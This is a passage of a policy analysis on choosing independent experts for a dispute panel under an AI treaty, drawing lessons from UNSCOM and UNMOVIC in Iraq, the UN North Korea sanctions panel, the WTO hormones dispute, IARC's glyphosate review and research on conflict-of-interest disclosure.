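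Declarations of interests would have done little to prevent the eavesdropping, because everybody knew which governments paid the inspectors. UNSCOM failed by letting one of those governments own the equipment, decode the recordings and decide who could read them. An AI panel would face the same risk if a state lent it both an engineer and the software for analysing a rival's logs. Most of the other inspectors had no part in the eavesdropping, but they could not easily protect their reputations, because Iraq could now dismiss all their findings as the work of spies.

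### Hiring and training a new group

The Council asked Celso Amorim, a Brazilian diplomat, to lead a review in early 1999. UNSCOM and the IAEA supplied 14 of the review panel's 20 members, so insiders helped to criticise the old system. The panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible.

The new body, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), followed that advice under Hans Blix, a Swedish former head of the IAEA. UNMOVIC's *Organizational plan for the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2000) made its staff subject to Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to take instructions from any government and governments to try to influence them. UNMOVIC would accept experts provided free of charge only in special circumstances and with Blix's approval. Governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence but would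 receive none in return.

UNMOVIC also bought commercial satellite images and set up its own screening laboratory, so that it relied less on equipment and analysis from a few states. It still borrowed surveillance aircraft, including an American U-2.

The known figures on nationality show how recruitment widened. The figures for UNMOVIC come from its report to the Council in late 2001 and from UN News' *Iraq*, which covers the commission's final report.

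| Date | Group | People | Nationalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1997 | UNSCOM experts in the region | About 100 | About 12 Americans; no full breakdown |
| January 1998 | Ritter's team | 16 | 9 American, 5 British, 1 Australian, 1 Russian |
| January 1998 | The whole operation around that team | 44 | 17 |
| November 2001 | UNMOVIC professional staff at headquarters | 46 | 24 |
| November 2001 | UNMOVIC roster | 180 | 36 |
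| 2007 | UNMOVIC roster when it closed | 350 | More than 50 |

A count of nationalities doesn't rule out a dominant group, since 46 people of 24 nationalities could include 23 from one country. Statements to the British Parliament are better evidence of the change. In November 1997 the government said it had provided 11 people to UNSCOM in response to requests for particular skills (Hansard (1997)). Five years later a minister could say only that "as far as we are aware" seven British citizens worked full-time for UNMOVIC, which had no duty to tell the government whom it hired (Hansard (2002)).

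Training was the other big change. UNSCOM had given its chief inspectors three days of preparation in Bahrain, and everyone else learned on the job. UNMOVIC required people to complete a course of about a month before joining its roster. The courses covered weapons technology, the civilian industries that can hide it, sampling, safety, and how to behave when the hosts are hostile. The fifth course, in Switzerland, had 54 participants of about 28 nationalities and brought the roster to about 230, according to UNMOVIC (2002). UNMOVIC hired people from the roster on short-term UN contracts as it needed them.

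A month-long course could not replace years of experience in a weapons factory, and UNMOVIC admits that process engineers, fermenter experts and missile engineers with the right background remained hard to find. But the courses could show an engineer from a civilian vaccine plant how the same equipment would look if someone were using it to grow anthrax. A similar course could teach people who run public supercomputers how a frontier developer organises its training logs.

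UNMOVIC had two advantages that an AI treaty body would have to arrange for itself. It received 0.8% of the money from Iraq's UN-supervised oil sales, so it could pay salaries without asking governments for donations. It also had time to hire and train staff, because Iraq kept inspectors out until November 2002. UNSCOM began inspecting within weeks of its creation, which it could not have done under UNMOVIC's hiring and training rules. A treaty body that waited for its first dispute before recruiting would probably end up borrowing staff, as UNSCOM did.

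### Did independence cost UNMOVIC its expertise?

Critics expected the new commission, UNMOVIC, to be weaker than its predecessor, UNSCOM. The American think tank CFR reported a complaint that UNMOVIC could not share classified information with intelligence agencies, which might then have less reason to help. The Washington Institute, also American, objected that some Council members were pressing UNMOVIC to leave out experienced arms control experts. By April 2000 about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left, and UNMOVIC kept perhaps a third of the experienced people.

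Between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in Iraq, 88 of which no inspector had visited before. It also had to write detailed reports for the Security Council, and its divisions competed for the few people experienced enough to lead a team or draft an assessment. With more veterans, it could have done both the inspections and the reports more thoroughly.

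Even so, the inspectors found about a dozen empty chemical warheads. They also brought in outside missile experts, who concluded that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 could fly further than 150 kilometres, and UNMOVIC then supervised the destruction of about 70 of these missiles. In January 2003 Blix told the Council that Iraq had given access to every site UNMOVIC wanted to inspect, and promptly in all but one case (UNMOVIC). Iraq probably did so more because American and British forces were gathering in the Gulf than because of the nationality of Blix's staff.

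The objection about intelligence is harder to settle. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* mentions allegations that governments did not share all the intelligence inspectors could have used. The intelligence they did share was poor. UNMOVIC investigated reports of underground facilities and mobile biological laboratories and found neither. Blix told the BBC in June 2003 that tips from intelligence agencies had led to finds in only three cases, none involving weapons of mass destruction.

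After the invasion in March 2003, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country with far more people and no obstruction from the Iraqi government. By the time it issued its final report, in the autumn of 2004, its leader was Duelfer, who had read the NSA's transcripts as UNSCOM's deputy chairman. The group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons stockpile in 1991 and had no stockpiles of banned weapons when the war began, so UNMOVIC had not missed a hidden arsenal. In late 2003, UNMOVIC had already told the Council that most of the group's announced findings concerned matters UNMOVIC knew about (UNMOVIC (2003)).

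This counts in favour of independent staff, but only up to a point. No arsenal existed, so nobody can know whether UNMOVIC would have found one. It also started with UNSCOM's archives, which seconded experts had built up over seven years, partly with foreign intelligence. The critics were probably right that seconded experts and secret information help most when a state is hiding an entire programme. Staff who don't work for governments are more useful when those governments are confident about bad evidence. In early 2003 Blix listed the questions that remained open and said that answering them would take months, without declaring Iraq either clean or guilty.

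A panel examining State B's training run would mostly have to check an accusation against records, which is closer to UNMOVIC's task than to UNSCOM's. Even if the panel were independent, governments might not wait for its findings. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq before UNMOVIC had finished its inspections.

UNMOVIC closed in June 2007. In its final report, it asked for ways to preserve its expertise, but no successor took over the 350 people on the roster. An official told The Herald that he hated to see the capability go, and that a new body would be hard to fund because Iraqi oil had paid for the old one. Specialists find other work and forget procedures, so a roster needs money for refresher courses even in years without a dispute.

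### Rival powers on the North Korea panel

The Security Council deliberately chose experts from the interested states for its panel on North Korea. It created the Panel of Experts in June 2009, after a North Korean nuclear test, to help the committee that oversees the sanctions. The panel had seven members at first and eight from 2013. They included one citizen of each of the Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States), one of Japan and one of South Korea. A South African held the eighth seat for several years. The UN appointed the members as independent experts, but their governments had usually proposed them.

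This gave the panel advantages that UNMOVIC lacked. Each power that enforced the sanctions could see how the panel reached its findings, and a report with Chinese and Russian signatures was hard to dismiss as American propaganda. The arrangement also gave each power someone who could object from inside the panel. In 2011 the Chinese member did not sign the panel's annual report, and China held up its publication.

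The best-documented dispute began in the summer of 2018, when the panel sent the committee a report that included alleged violations by Russians, and Russia blocked its release. The panel then changed the text. In September Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the UN, accused Russia of pressuring the experts into the changes and called the new version tainted, and the United States blocked its release. Vasily Nebenzya, the Russian ambassador, replied that the panel had become politicised and was following Washington's line. The UN published neither version, though journalists had already reported much of the contents.

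Outsiders could not tell from this exchange whether Russia had censored the report or corrected it. A government that a panel accuses should be able to point out mistakes, and the experts should fix them. The panel would have had a stronger position if it had published each requested change with its reason for accepting or refusing it. An AI panel could do this without revealing trade secrets, since most requests would concern wording or the strength of the evidence.

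The eight experts still agreed on a great deal. In July 2013 Panama stopped a North Korean freighter, the Chong Chon Gang, carrying Soviet-designed weapons from Cuba under sacks of sugar. The panel traced the company that operated the ship and concluded that the shipment broke the sanctions, and a year later the committee blacklisted the company. In its last main report, in March 2024, the panel described 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion, and said it was investigating reports of North Korean arms exports.

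The experts probably agreed more easily when the evidence implicated North Korea or a smaller state than when it implicated a permanent member of the Security Council. Most disputes under an AI treaty would involve China or the United States, and if a panel had members from both, their votes could cancel out.

### How one vote ended the panel

The panel's mandate expired every year unless the Council renewed it. On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal, which 13 of the Council's 15 members had supported. China abstained. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) notes that the mandate ran out on 30 April 2024. The sanctions and the sanctions committee remain, but the committee no longer has investigators.

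Russia argued that the sanctions were out of date, that the Council should reconsider them every year, and that the panel was no longer objective. Its opponents pointed out that Russia was by then firing North Korean missiles at Ukraine, which would have made it a subject of the panel's next reports. They had the stronger case, because Russia had voted for these sanctions and for earlier renewals of the panel. But as a permanent member of the Council, Russia could veto the panel's renewal without persuading anyone.

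UNSCOM was better protected because its mandate had no expiry date. Ending it required a Security Council resolution, which the United States or Britain could have vetoed. When Russia wanted UNSCOM gone in 1999, it had to negotiate for most of a year and then abstained in the vote on the replacement. An AI treaty could protect its panel in the same way, by keeping it in existence unless a large majority of the parties votes to close it. Replacing individual members every few years would prevent them from becoming entrenched.

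### The team that eleven states formed

In October 2024, eleven countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the old panel's work. They are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States. The group includes five of the countries that had supplied members to the panel, but not China or Russia.

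The team doesn't need a rival's permission to publish. Its second report, from October 2025, found that North Korean hackers had stolen at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of that year, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. Its latest report, *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (MSMT, 16 September 2026), estimates that North Korea earned between $450 million and $800 million in 2025 from workers abroad, whom UN resolutions required every country to send home by 2019. It also accuses the Russian government of disguising such workers as students, and reports that some are building military drones in Russia. After what happened in 2018, a panel with a Russian member would have struggled to publish those claims about Russia.

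This freedom has a drawback, which shows in MSMT's wide estimate of the total number of workers, between 35,600 and 101,280. Between 20,000 and 70,000 of them are in China and between 15,000 and 30,000 in Russia. Those two countries account for about 98% of both the low and the high total. Chinese and Russian officials could narrow the range considerably, because they run the borders and issue the visas. The old panel could not force them to help either, but it could write to them on behalf of the Council.

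The team gets its information from its member governments and public sources, which creates a problem similar to UNSCOM's. Readers have to trust eleven governments that all favour the sanctions, and some of the evidence is presumably secret. MSMT sensibly warned 35 countries before publishing its latest report, and printed the replies that contained new information or described action. An AI panel should also give an accused company and its government a chance to reply before publication, with a short deadline.

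North Korea rejects the team completely. In January 2026 it called the team's activities illegal and said they had nothing to do with the UN (The Standard, *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity KCNA says*). In September it dismissed the team as an American-backed "ghost group" (Hou 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*). North Korea would have rejected almost any investigator, so its rejection is weak evidence about the team's quality. The reactions of countries outside the dispute are more informative.

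*Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (Greig, 2026) says that Vietnam, Laos, Pakistan and Argentina had taken steps by July in response to the team's second report. Argentina froze assets and opened an investigation into a woman suspected of laundering the workers' earnings. The article mistakenly calls the team's work a UN report, so the team may still be benefiting from the authority of the body it replaced. In October 2026 the eleven countries and the EU issued a joint statement backing the findings and welcoming new American, Australian and EU sanctions (The Korea Times, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*, 2026), though most of those governments were endorsing their own team.

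If State B closed an AI treaty's panel, State A and its allies could set up a similar team. The team could publish what it learned about a suspicious data centre from satellites, chip sales and former employees, and other countries might act on the findings. But the team could not open the company's training logs, and State B would have no reason to believe it if it claimed to have done so.

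## Which ties disqualify an expert: the WTO hormones dispute and WHO's cancer agency

Some ties come from an expert's own work instead of from a current job or a government. A scientist who helped write a safety assessment has a reason to defend it, and one whose laboratory depends on a company's grants has a reason not to offend the company. Ties like these are hard to police because the experts who have them are often the ones who know most. In 2008 the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled on whether experts' past work was a conflict in a dispute over beef. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), has a separate category for experts whose knowledge it wants but whose conflicts it can't ignore, which lets them join the discussion but not take part in the decision.

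### Six scientists and a beef ban

The European Communities, as the EU was then known in trade law, banned meat from cattle given any of six growth hormones. WTO rules required a scientific risk assessment to justify the ban, and in 1998 the WTO found that there wasn't one. The United States and Canada imposed sanctions on European exports. The Communities paid for 17 new studies, reissued the ban in 2003 and argued that the sanctions should end. The WTO's 2008 appeal ruling in the case, *United States – Continued Suspension*, describes how the panel that first heard the dispute looked for scientists to explain the evidence.

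The panel asked three international bodies, including IARC, and then the parties for names. They suggested 71 people, of whom 40 were available and 35 supplied a CV and details of possible conflicts. One party or another objected to all but one of them. Only six of the available experts had extensive knowledge of risk analysis, and all six drew objections.

The panel turned away people with close links to drug companies, officials who made policy on the hormones, and campaigners. In March 2006 it chose six scientists and consulted them individually. The European Communities had wanted the experts to write a joint report, but the panel expected such a report to contain only what they could all agree on, and it wanted to hear dissenting views.

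Two of the six were Jacques Boisseau, a former director of the French agency for veterinary medicines, and Alan Boobis, a toxicologist at Imperial College London. Both had served on the Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), which advises WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and had assessed the same hormones. In 1999, with Boisseau as chair and Boobis as one of two rapporteurs, JECFA concluded that residues of three of the hormones in meat were not a health concern. The Communities' case was largely that JECFA's work was outdated and incomplete.

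The Communities asked the panel to drop both men, and gave several reasons. The panel rejected them all, and on appeal only one succeeded.

| Objection | Panel's answer | Appeal ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Both men had worked on the JECFA assessments under challenge | This made them more useful | The panel should not have consulted them |
| Boisseau had told the French Senate in 1996 that the natural hormones were safe | He was talking about medical treatment | Objection rejected |
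| Boobis had funding from drug companies | The companies did not work on veterinary drugs or hormones | Objection rejected, because the Communities had no evidence of a link |
| Boisseau had not properly declared his interests | His disclosure was sufficient | The form was inadequate, but his CV filled the gap |

Boisseau had written on his form that, as a former civil servant, he had no conflict of interest. He didn't mention JECFA. The appeal judges said that the panel should decide whether he had a conflict, and that someone who works for a government can still have one. A declaration form should therefore ask experts for facts and let someone else decide whether those facts amount to a conflict.

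The panel had serious reasons for keeping Boisseau and Boobis. Both sides had cited JECFA's work at length, and its members were well placed to explain it. Scientists also routinely review new evidence and change their minds. JECFA decides by consensus, so in the panel's view its reports did not belong to any one member. The panel called the two men the best choices among "the very few individuals available", and Canada warned that excluding them would make it very difficult to cover every field.

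### The legal test

The WTO's Appellate Body, its appeal court, overruled the panel in October 2008. The WTO's rules of conduct require experts to disclose anything likely to affect their independence or impartiality, or to raise "justifiable doubts" about them. Under the Appellate Body's test, disclosing a tie does not automatically exclude an expert. The panel must check the facts and decide, objectively and with reasons, whether the tie is likely to affect the expert's independence or impartiality, or whether doubts about them are justified. If so, it must not appoint the expert.

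Expertise and strong opinions do not disqualify an expert under this test. The judges expected experts to hold "even very strong views" on their subject. Three circumstances together caused the problem: the two men had taken part in JECFA's assessments, those assessments were central to the dispute, and the panel had asked the men to judge a rival assessment that rejected JECFA's approach.

The panel put 62 written questions to the six scientists. Boisseau answered 59 and Boobis 45, which together made up 104 of the 168 answers. Boisseau measured the Communities' assessment against JECFA's limits on daily intake. When the United States asked whether the evidence on five of the hormones was good enough for a risk assessment, Boobis said he could speak only for JECFA, and that "in our view we had enough information". Neither man was being dishonest, but the judges thought that anyone in their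 position would be inclined to favour JECFA's approach.

The judges also addressed the panel's other arguments. They reasoned that people who join a consensus tend to identify with it, whatever compromises they made, and Boobis himself had told the panel that JECFA had been unanimous since at least 1997. The Communities had argued that journals do not send a paper for peer review to the people whose theories it attacks. The judges accepted that scientists constantly review each other's work, but thought this did not make it proper to ask these two to assess a critique of their own work.

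The Appellate Body said it did not want to make choosing experts harder than it already was, but that practical difficulties "cannot displace" the parties' right to a fair hearing. It did not explain what a panel should do if every qualified person fails the test. The ruling suggests one way out, because much of its criticism concerns the breadth of the questions the experts were asked. The panel would have been in a stronger position if it had asked Boisseau and Boobis only to explain what JECFA did, and had asked other people whether the Communities' critique was sound.

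The European Communities objected in writing four days after the panel announced its choice of experts, but the appeal ruling came two and a half years later. The judges said the problem with the experts could by itself invalidate the panel's main findings on the ban. They reversed those findings after examining other errors too, but did not settle whether the ban was lawful. The European Communities called the ruling one of the Appellate Body's most important, according to a WTO (2008) news item, even though its exports still faced sanctions. The panel had judged the original objection to its experts itself, and an AI treaty should give decisions on such objections to someone other than the body that chose the experts.

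### A scientist who designed the disputed test

Suppose State A bases its accusation on a method that estimates training computation from a model's test scores. The company in State B replies that the method fails when a developer selects its training data unusually well. The scientist who invented the method would be an obvious candidate for the panel, but would fail the WTO's test because they would have to judge an attack on their own work. A sole inventor has, if anything, a closer tie to the disputed work than a committee member does.

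But if the company accepts the method and the dispute is about a week missing from the logs, the scientist's past work is ordinary expertise. Similarly, a METR researcher who decided how to count cheating in a software test could judge whether a company had tampered with its chip records, but should not judge a complaint that METR counts cheating wrongly. Eligibility therefore depends on the question, so a treaty body can't settle it permanently when an expert joins the roster.

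If criticising a method disqualifies its authors, State B has a reason to criticise every published method. AI papers often have many authors, so each criticism could exclude many experts. The WTO's requirement that doubts be objective and substantiated gives some protection. A treaty could also require State B to set out its technical criticism in full before objecting to anyone on that basis, and the secretariat could reject an objection if the method made no difference to the case. The disqualification rule would also have to apply to the inventor of any rival method that State B preferred.

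### IARC's invited specialists

Vincent Cogliano, one of the other four scientists in the hormones case, was then running IARC's evaluations of what causes cancer. Each evaluation ends with an eight-day meeting in Lyon, where experts classify substances by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer in people. The current rules, in IARC (2019), divide participants into five classes.

| Class | Drafting | Discussion | Classification |
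|---|---|---|---|
| Working Group members | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invited specialists | Only on how people are exposed | Yes | No |
| Representatives of health agencies | No | When the chair allows | No |
| Observers, including from companies | No | When the chair allows | No |
| IARC's own staff | On request | Yes | Only to explain the rules |

Only Working Group members can chair the meeting or a subgroup. An invited specialist has "critical knowledge and experience" but also a conflict of interest serious enough to bar them from influencing the classification. Invited specialists can describe how a factory makes a chemical, for example, but they can't draft text on the cancer data or take part in the group's decision. The group tries to reach a consensus, which the older rules in IARC's *Preamble* (2006) define as broad agreement, and the chair may poll members if it is unclear whether they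 agree.

IARC is much less strict than the WTO about experts' past work. Its Working Group members have usually published research on the substance in question, which IARC regards as a qualification. Under the 2006 rules, someone unconnected with a study must write or review the summary of it. This is reasonable for a meeting that weighs many studies and has no accused party. In the hormones case, a single assessment was under attack and the people who wrote it were answering most of the questions, so reassigning a few summaries would not have helped. A treaty body could use IARC's rule for a general review of evaluation methods and the WTO's for a case about a named company.

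### The glyphosate meeting of 2015

In March 2015, sixteen Working Group members classified glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup, as "probably carcinogenic to humans". They found limited evidence that it causes cancer in people and strong evidence that it damages genetic material, and they relied heavily on animal studies. Hundreds of American cancer patients later sued Monsanto.

The meeting had one invited specialist, Christopher Portier, a retired head of an American government health agency. According to IARC's *List of Participants* (2015), he received a part-time salary from the Environmental Defense Fund, an environmental campaign group. Of the six observers, one represented Monsanto, one represented another pesticide maker, and one represented the industry's European trade association. IARC allowed members to have some ties. It accepted Peter Egeghy, an American government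 scientist, as a full member, although industry-funded bodies had paid him travel expenses averaging less than $2,000 a year. He was ultimately unable to attend.

Critics of the meeting's membership complained mainly about Portier's role. The American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group that has taken money from industry, charges in *Claims That Criticism of IARC Are Industry-Driven Do IARC More Harm Than Good* that Portier proposed the review of glyphosate, then took part in it, and within weeks became a consultant to two law firms suing Monsanto. Corporate Europe Observatory (2017), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, interviewed Portier and confirmed that an American law firm had hired him, but considered most of the accusations false.

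IARC's director, Christopher Wild, told members of the US Congress in a January 2018 reply that Portier had chaired a 21-person committee that recommended more than 80 substances for review, including glyphosate, and that IARC's staff had made the final choice. Wild (2018) added that IARC knew of no contract between Portier and the lawyers at the time of the meeting, and that nobody present, including Monsanto's observer, had reported undue influence.

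That observer, Thomas Sorahan, provided the best evidence that the meeting was properly run. Four days after it ended, before the public argument had really begun, he emailed Monsanto, the company with the most to lose. He told it privately that the meeting had "followed the IARC guidelines" and that the chairs and invited experts had been ready to respond to all his comments. The email came out in later lawsuits (Le Monde's *In order to save glyphosate, the Monsanto corporation has undertaken an effort to destroy the United Nations' cancer agency*).

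His email can't show whether Portier changed anyone's mind. Portier could read every draft and speak in the discussions, and his class of participant exists so that people with such knowledge can persuade others. IARC also keeps drafts confidential and does not record which member suggested a change, so outsiders can't check whether his remarks led to any. When Reuters compared a leaked draft with the published text and accused IARC of removing findings favourable to glyphosate, IARC (2018) replied that most of the changes concerned a review article co-written by a Monsanto scientist. The group had found that the article didn't give enough detail to be checked independently. That reason is plausible, but readers have to rely on the group's own account.

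IARC defends confidentiality as protection against pressure, which was considerable. IARC (2017) says Reuters had approached 16 members about their scientific debates, and IARC had to remind all parties not to intimidate scientists. An AI panel could keep its members' discussions private and still log any comment by an invited specialist that led to a change in the text, which would expose only the people whose influence is in doubt.

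The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, also objects to the classes themselves. It complains that IARC admits experts from outside universities and research institutes only as observers, as if their employers made them biased. The glyphosate list only partly supports this complaint. One subgroup chair ran a consulting company, and several members worked for government regulators. But no Working Group member came from a pesticide company, though companies held much of the knowledge about the product.

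Not all critics thought membership was the problem. In testimony to the House Science Committee, a scientist who had published a critique of the classification mentioned the dispute over the invited specialist but objected instead that the group had misjudged the evidence on rodents. IARC's defenders, in *IARC Monographs Program and public health under siege by corporate interests* (2018), blamed a campaign by companies with money at stake. But the objection about rodents needs a scientific answer whoever benefits from it, and stricter rules on conflicts of interest would not have resolved it.

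IARC's 2019 revision tightened some rules. The declaration now expressly covers public statements and payment as an expert witness. Working Group members should also avoid paid work related to the substance until IARC has published the full volume. As written, that rule does not cover invited specialists such as Portier, so it would not have stopped him from working for the law firms. A treaty body should apply any such rule to everyone who has seen the confidential evidence, including people without a vote.

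### Alan Boobis and the 2016 pesticide meeting

In May 2016 a joint WHO and FAO meeting on pesticide residues concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people through their diet. This did not strictly contradict IARC, because IARC had asked whether glyphosate can cause cancer at all, while the joint meeting asked how likely it was to do so at the levels found in food.

The chairman was Alan Boobis, who had advised the WTO panel. The Guardian reported that he was also vice-president of the European branch of the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), a research body funded largely by companies. His co-chair, Angelo Moretto, sat on the board of an ILSI affiliate, the Health and Environmental Sciences Institute. In 2012 ILSI received $500,000 from Monsanto and $528,500 from a pesticide trade association. Boobis replied that his posts at the institute were unpaid. WHO did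 not withdraw the finding.

An unpaid post is a weaker tie than a salary, and this money went to an institute with many projects. But a chairman has more influence than an ordinary member, and someone who helps run a body that depends on donations has some reason to keep the donors content. IARC has been stricter about a similar tie. Its *List of Participants* (2018) includes two invited specialists at a November 2018 meeting to advise on IARC's rules. One was an expert witness for people suing companies, and the other co-chaired a HESI committee. IARC kept both out of the decision by inviting them only as specialists, while the joint meeting had let someone from HESI's board help run it.

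Boobis's two disputes also show why a label like "conflicted" is of little use. In the WTO case, the judges dismissed the objection about industry money for lack of evidence but upheld the one about his past work. The 2016 complaint was about industry money. He was a highly qualified toxicologist throughout, and nobody proved in either case that he had slanted his advice.

### Three systems of disclosure

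Health and climate bodies differ over who may see an expert's declaration.

| Body | What outsiders can see | When |
|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Each expert's declaration, in an online database | While the expert is on the agency's list |
| IARC | Names, employers and a summary of interests | About two months before the meeting, and in the published volume |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | The policy, but not the completed forms | Never, as a rule |

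The European Medicines Agency advises the EU on which medicines to approve. For each type of interest, it restricts what the expert may do. Many ties no longer restrict an expert after three years. But if someone led the development of a medicine at a drug company, the agency bars that person from decisions on it for life. This is close to how the WTO treated past work, with the advantage that candidates know the rules in advance.

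The IARC/WHO code of conduct asks experts to disclose "biases" as well as interests. IARC also publishes the experts' names early, partly so that people can report ties that an expert failed to declare. Because this also lets lobbyists identify the experts, IARC forbids outsiders to contact them and threatens to publicise any attempt to influence them.

The IPCC adopted its conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after an outside review criticised it for not having one. The policy distinguishes a conflict of interest from a strong opinion, and relies on balanced author teams to deal with opinions. IPCC officers review authors' disclosure forms in confidence. Confidentiality probably encourages fuller answers, especially from people whose governments or employers dislike publicity. But it also means that readers cannot see what authors declared, much as readers of the UN AI panel's report have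 not seen its members' declarations.

IARC's timing is its most useful feature for an AI roster to copy. A rival state will investigate every expert anyway, and it is better for everyone if it discovers an undeclared consultancy two months before the panel issues a finding than two months after.

### Does disclosure reduce bias?

Research that a company pays for tends to favour the company. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers comparing industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The industry-funded studies reached favourable conclusions 34% more often. This does not prove distortion, since companies may choose to test products that are likely to work. But the industry-funded studies did not look worse on the usual measures of quality, so a reader could not easily have told them apart from the others.

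The evidence on advisers is less certain. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020) reviewed 21 studies of medical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and review articles. Overall, authors with financial conflicts made favourable recommendations 26% more often than those without. For advisory committees, which most resemble a treaty panel, the figure was 20%, and the margin of error just included no effect.

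Pham-Kanter (2014) examined the votes of nearly 1,400 members of committees that advise the American drug regulator. Members with no financial ties voted for a company's product about 52% of the time, compared with about 63% for members with ties only to that company. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such lean, which fits the ozone panel's experience that competing interests can check one another. The ties were not randomly assigned, so the company may have funded experts who were already sympathetic. A treaty body would have reason to worry about these experts in either case.

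Disclosing a tie does not reliably correct for the bias it creates. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), students estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with advice from people who had a better view. Advisers suggested about $16 on average when they were paid for the accuracy of the student's estimate, and about $20 when they were paid more for a higher estimate. When they also had to disclose this incentive, the average rose to about $24. The students discounted the advice, but by too little, and their estimates were worse than without disclosure. The advisers may have felt that the warning entitled them to exaggerate.

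Experts do not seem to make much use of declarations either. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial with 1,480 manuscripts at a medical journal, showing the authors' declarations to only some reviewers. Those reviewers gave an average quality score of 2.74 out of 5, compared with 2.70 from the others, which is no real difference.

Disclosure works better when people can still avoid the conflict. In experiments by Sah and Loewenstein (2014), advisers who knew they would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to turn it down. An engineer who hopes to join a treaty's roster might refuse consulting work for an AI developer if it would appear in a public register. Once an expert has the tie, the declaration mainly helps the appointing body, which can exclude the person or limit their role. A government that reads in a footnote that a panel member once took money from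 the accused company cannot tell how far to adjust the finding.

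## Staffing a panel for an AI treaty: a worked example

Published proposals for an AI treaty cover in detail how to count chips and where to put cameras, but give much less detail on who would judge a dispute. A treaty body would have to borrow most of its staffing rules from other fields. This section applies those rules together to the dispute between State A and State B, using invented numbers where no real ones exist.

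### What the drafts say about experts

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the limit in our dispute, and monitor those above 10²². An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The council would appoint the director-general of a technical body and could dismiss them, and either country could veto the body's decisions.

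Both countries also have a say over individual experts. Inspectors representing the United States and China must be on site and approve each monitored run in writing before it begins. The accusing and accused states must both accept the team for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The technical body keeps lists of approved inspectors for these visits. The draft doesn't say who may nominate people for the lists or what nominees must know. It has no nationality cap, conflict-of-interest rule or cooling-off period, so an engineer could inspect a former employer a week after leaving if both governments agreed.

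Requiring the rival's consent is a safeguard, since State A would be unlikely to accept someone who had just left the accused company. But the draft sets no limit on refusals, and its voting rule could stop a case before anyone picks a team. The council acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory or a finding against itself, however good the available experts were.

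*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an alternative on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this problem. Its council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for states elected by region, and a simple majority can approve an inspection. But the agency would be "staffed by diplomats and technical experts from signatory countries", which sounds like secondment, the arrangement that gave governments so much influence over UNSCOM in Iraq. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested separating states from experts more clearly in the UN's AI panel, with a council of 40 states and a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts.

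Other proposals deliberately leave staffing to someone else. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), also from MIRI, calls the design of a verification body "primarily a political rather than technical question". *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists institutions as one of the three parts of an AI agreement but analyses only the technology. This division of labour is sensible for engineers, but it leaves the political questions, including staffing, unanswered.

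Some proposals would build on existing organisations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes that a network of government AI safety institutes oversee audits, with authority to pause development. Each government would choose its own institute's experts, and the American institute had three directors in half a year. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of the institutes and the AI summits, but treats inspections as a long-term goal, noting that the IAEA took 13 years from its founding to agree on its inspection model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports a proposal for the UN to convene a similar agency by 2028, which would have its inspection rules in 2041 if it followed the IAEA's timetable.

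Arms control has more experience of choosing inspectors. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. In treaties with more members, an institution supplied the inspectors 47% of the time. These figures show what governments were willing to sign but don't measure how well the inspectors worked. They suggest that a treaty between only the United States and China would probably begin with each side's own inspectors, as the MIRI draft does. For a wider AI treaty, Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new inspectorate modelled on the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they list "how to staff it professionally" among the work still to do.

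### From 1,000 people to twelve

Suppose that 1,000 people in the world have hands-on experience of training frontier models. All the numbers in this example are invented. The treaty body removes five groups in turn, and the size of the roster is

people left = starting pool × share left after each filter

where each share is a fraction of the people who passed the earlier filters. Here that gives 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.67, or about 12.

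| Filter | Share left | People left | Final roster without this filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current employees of frontier developers | 20% | 200 | 60 |
| People who left a developer in the past two years | 60% | 120 | 20 |
| Holders of developers' shares | 50% | 60 | 24 |
| Nationals of State A or State B | 30% | 18 | 40 |
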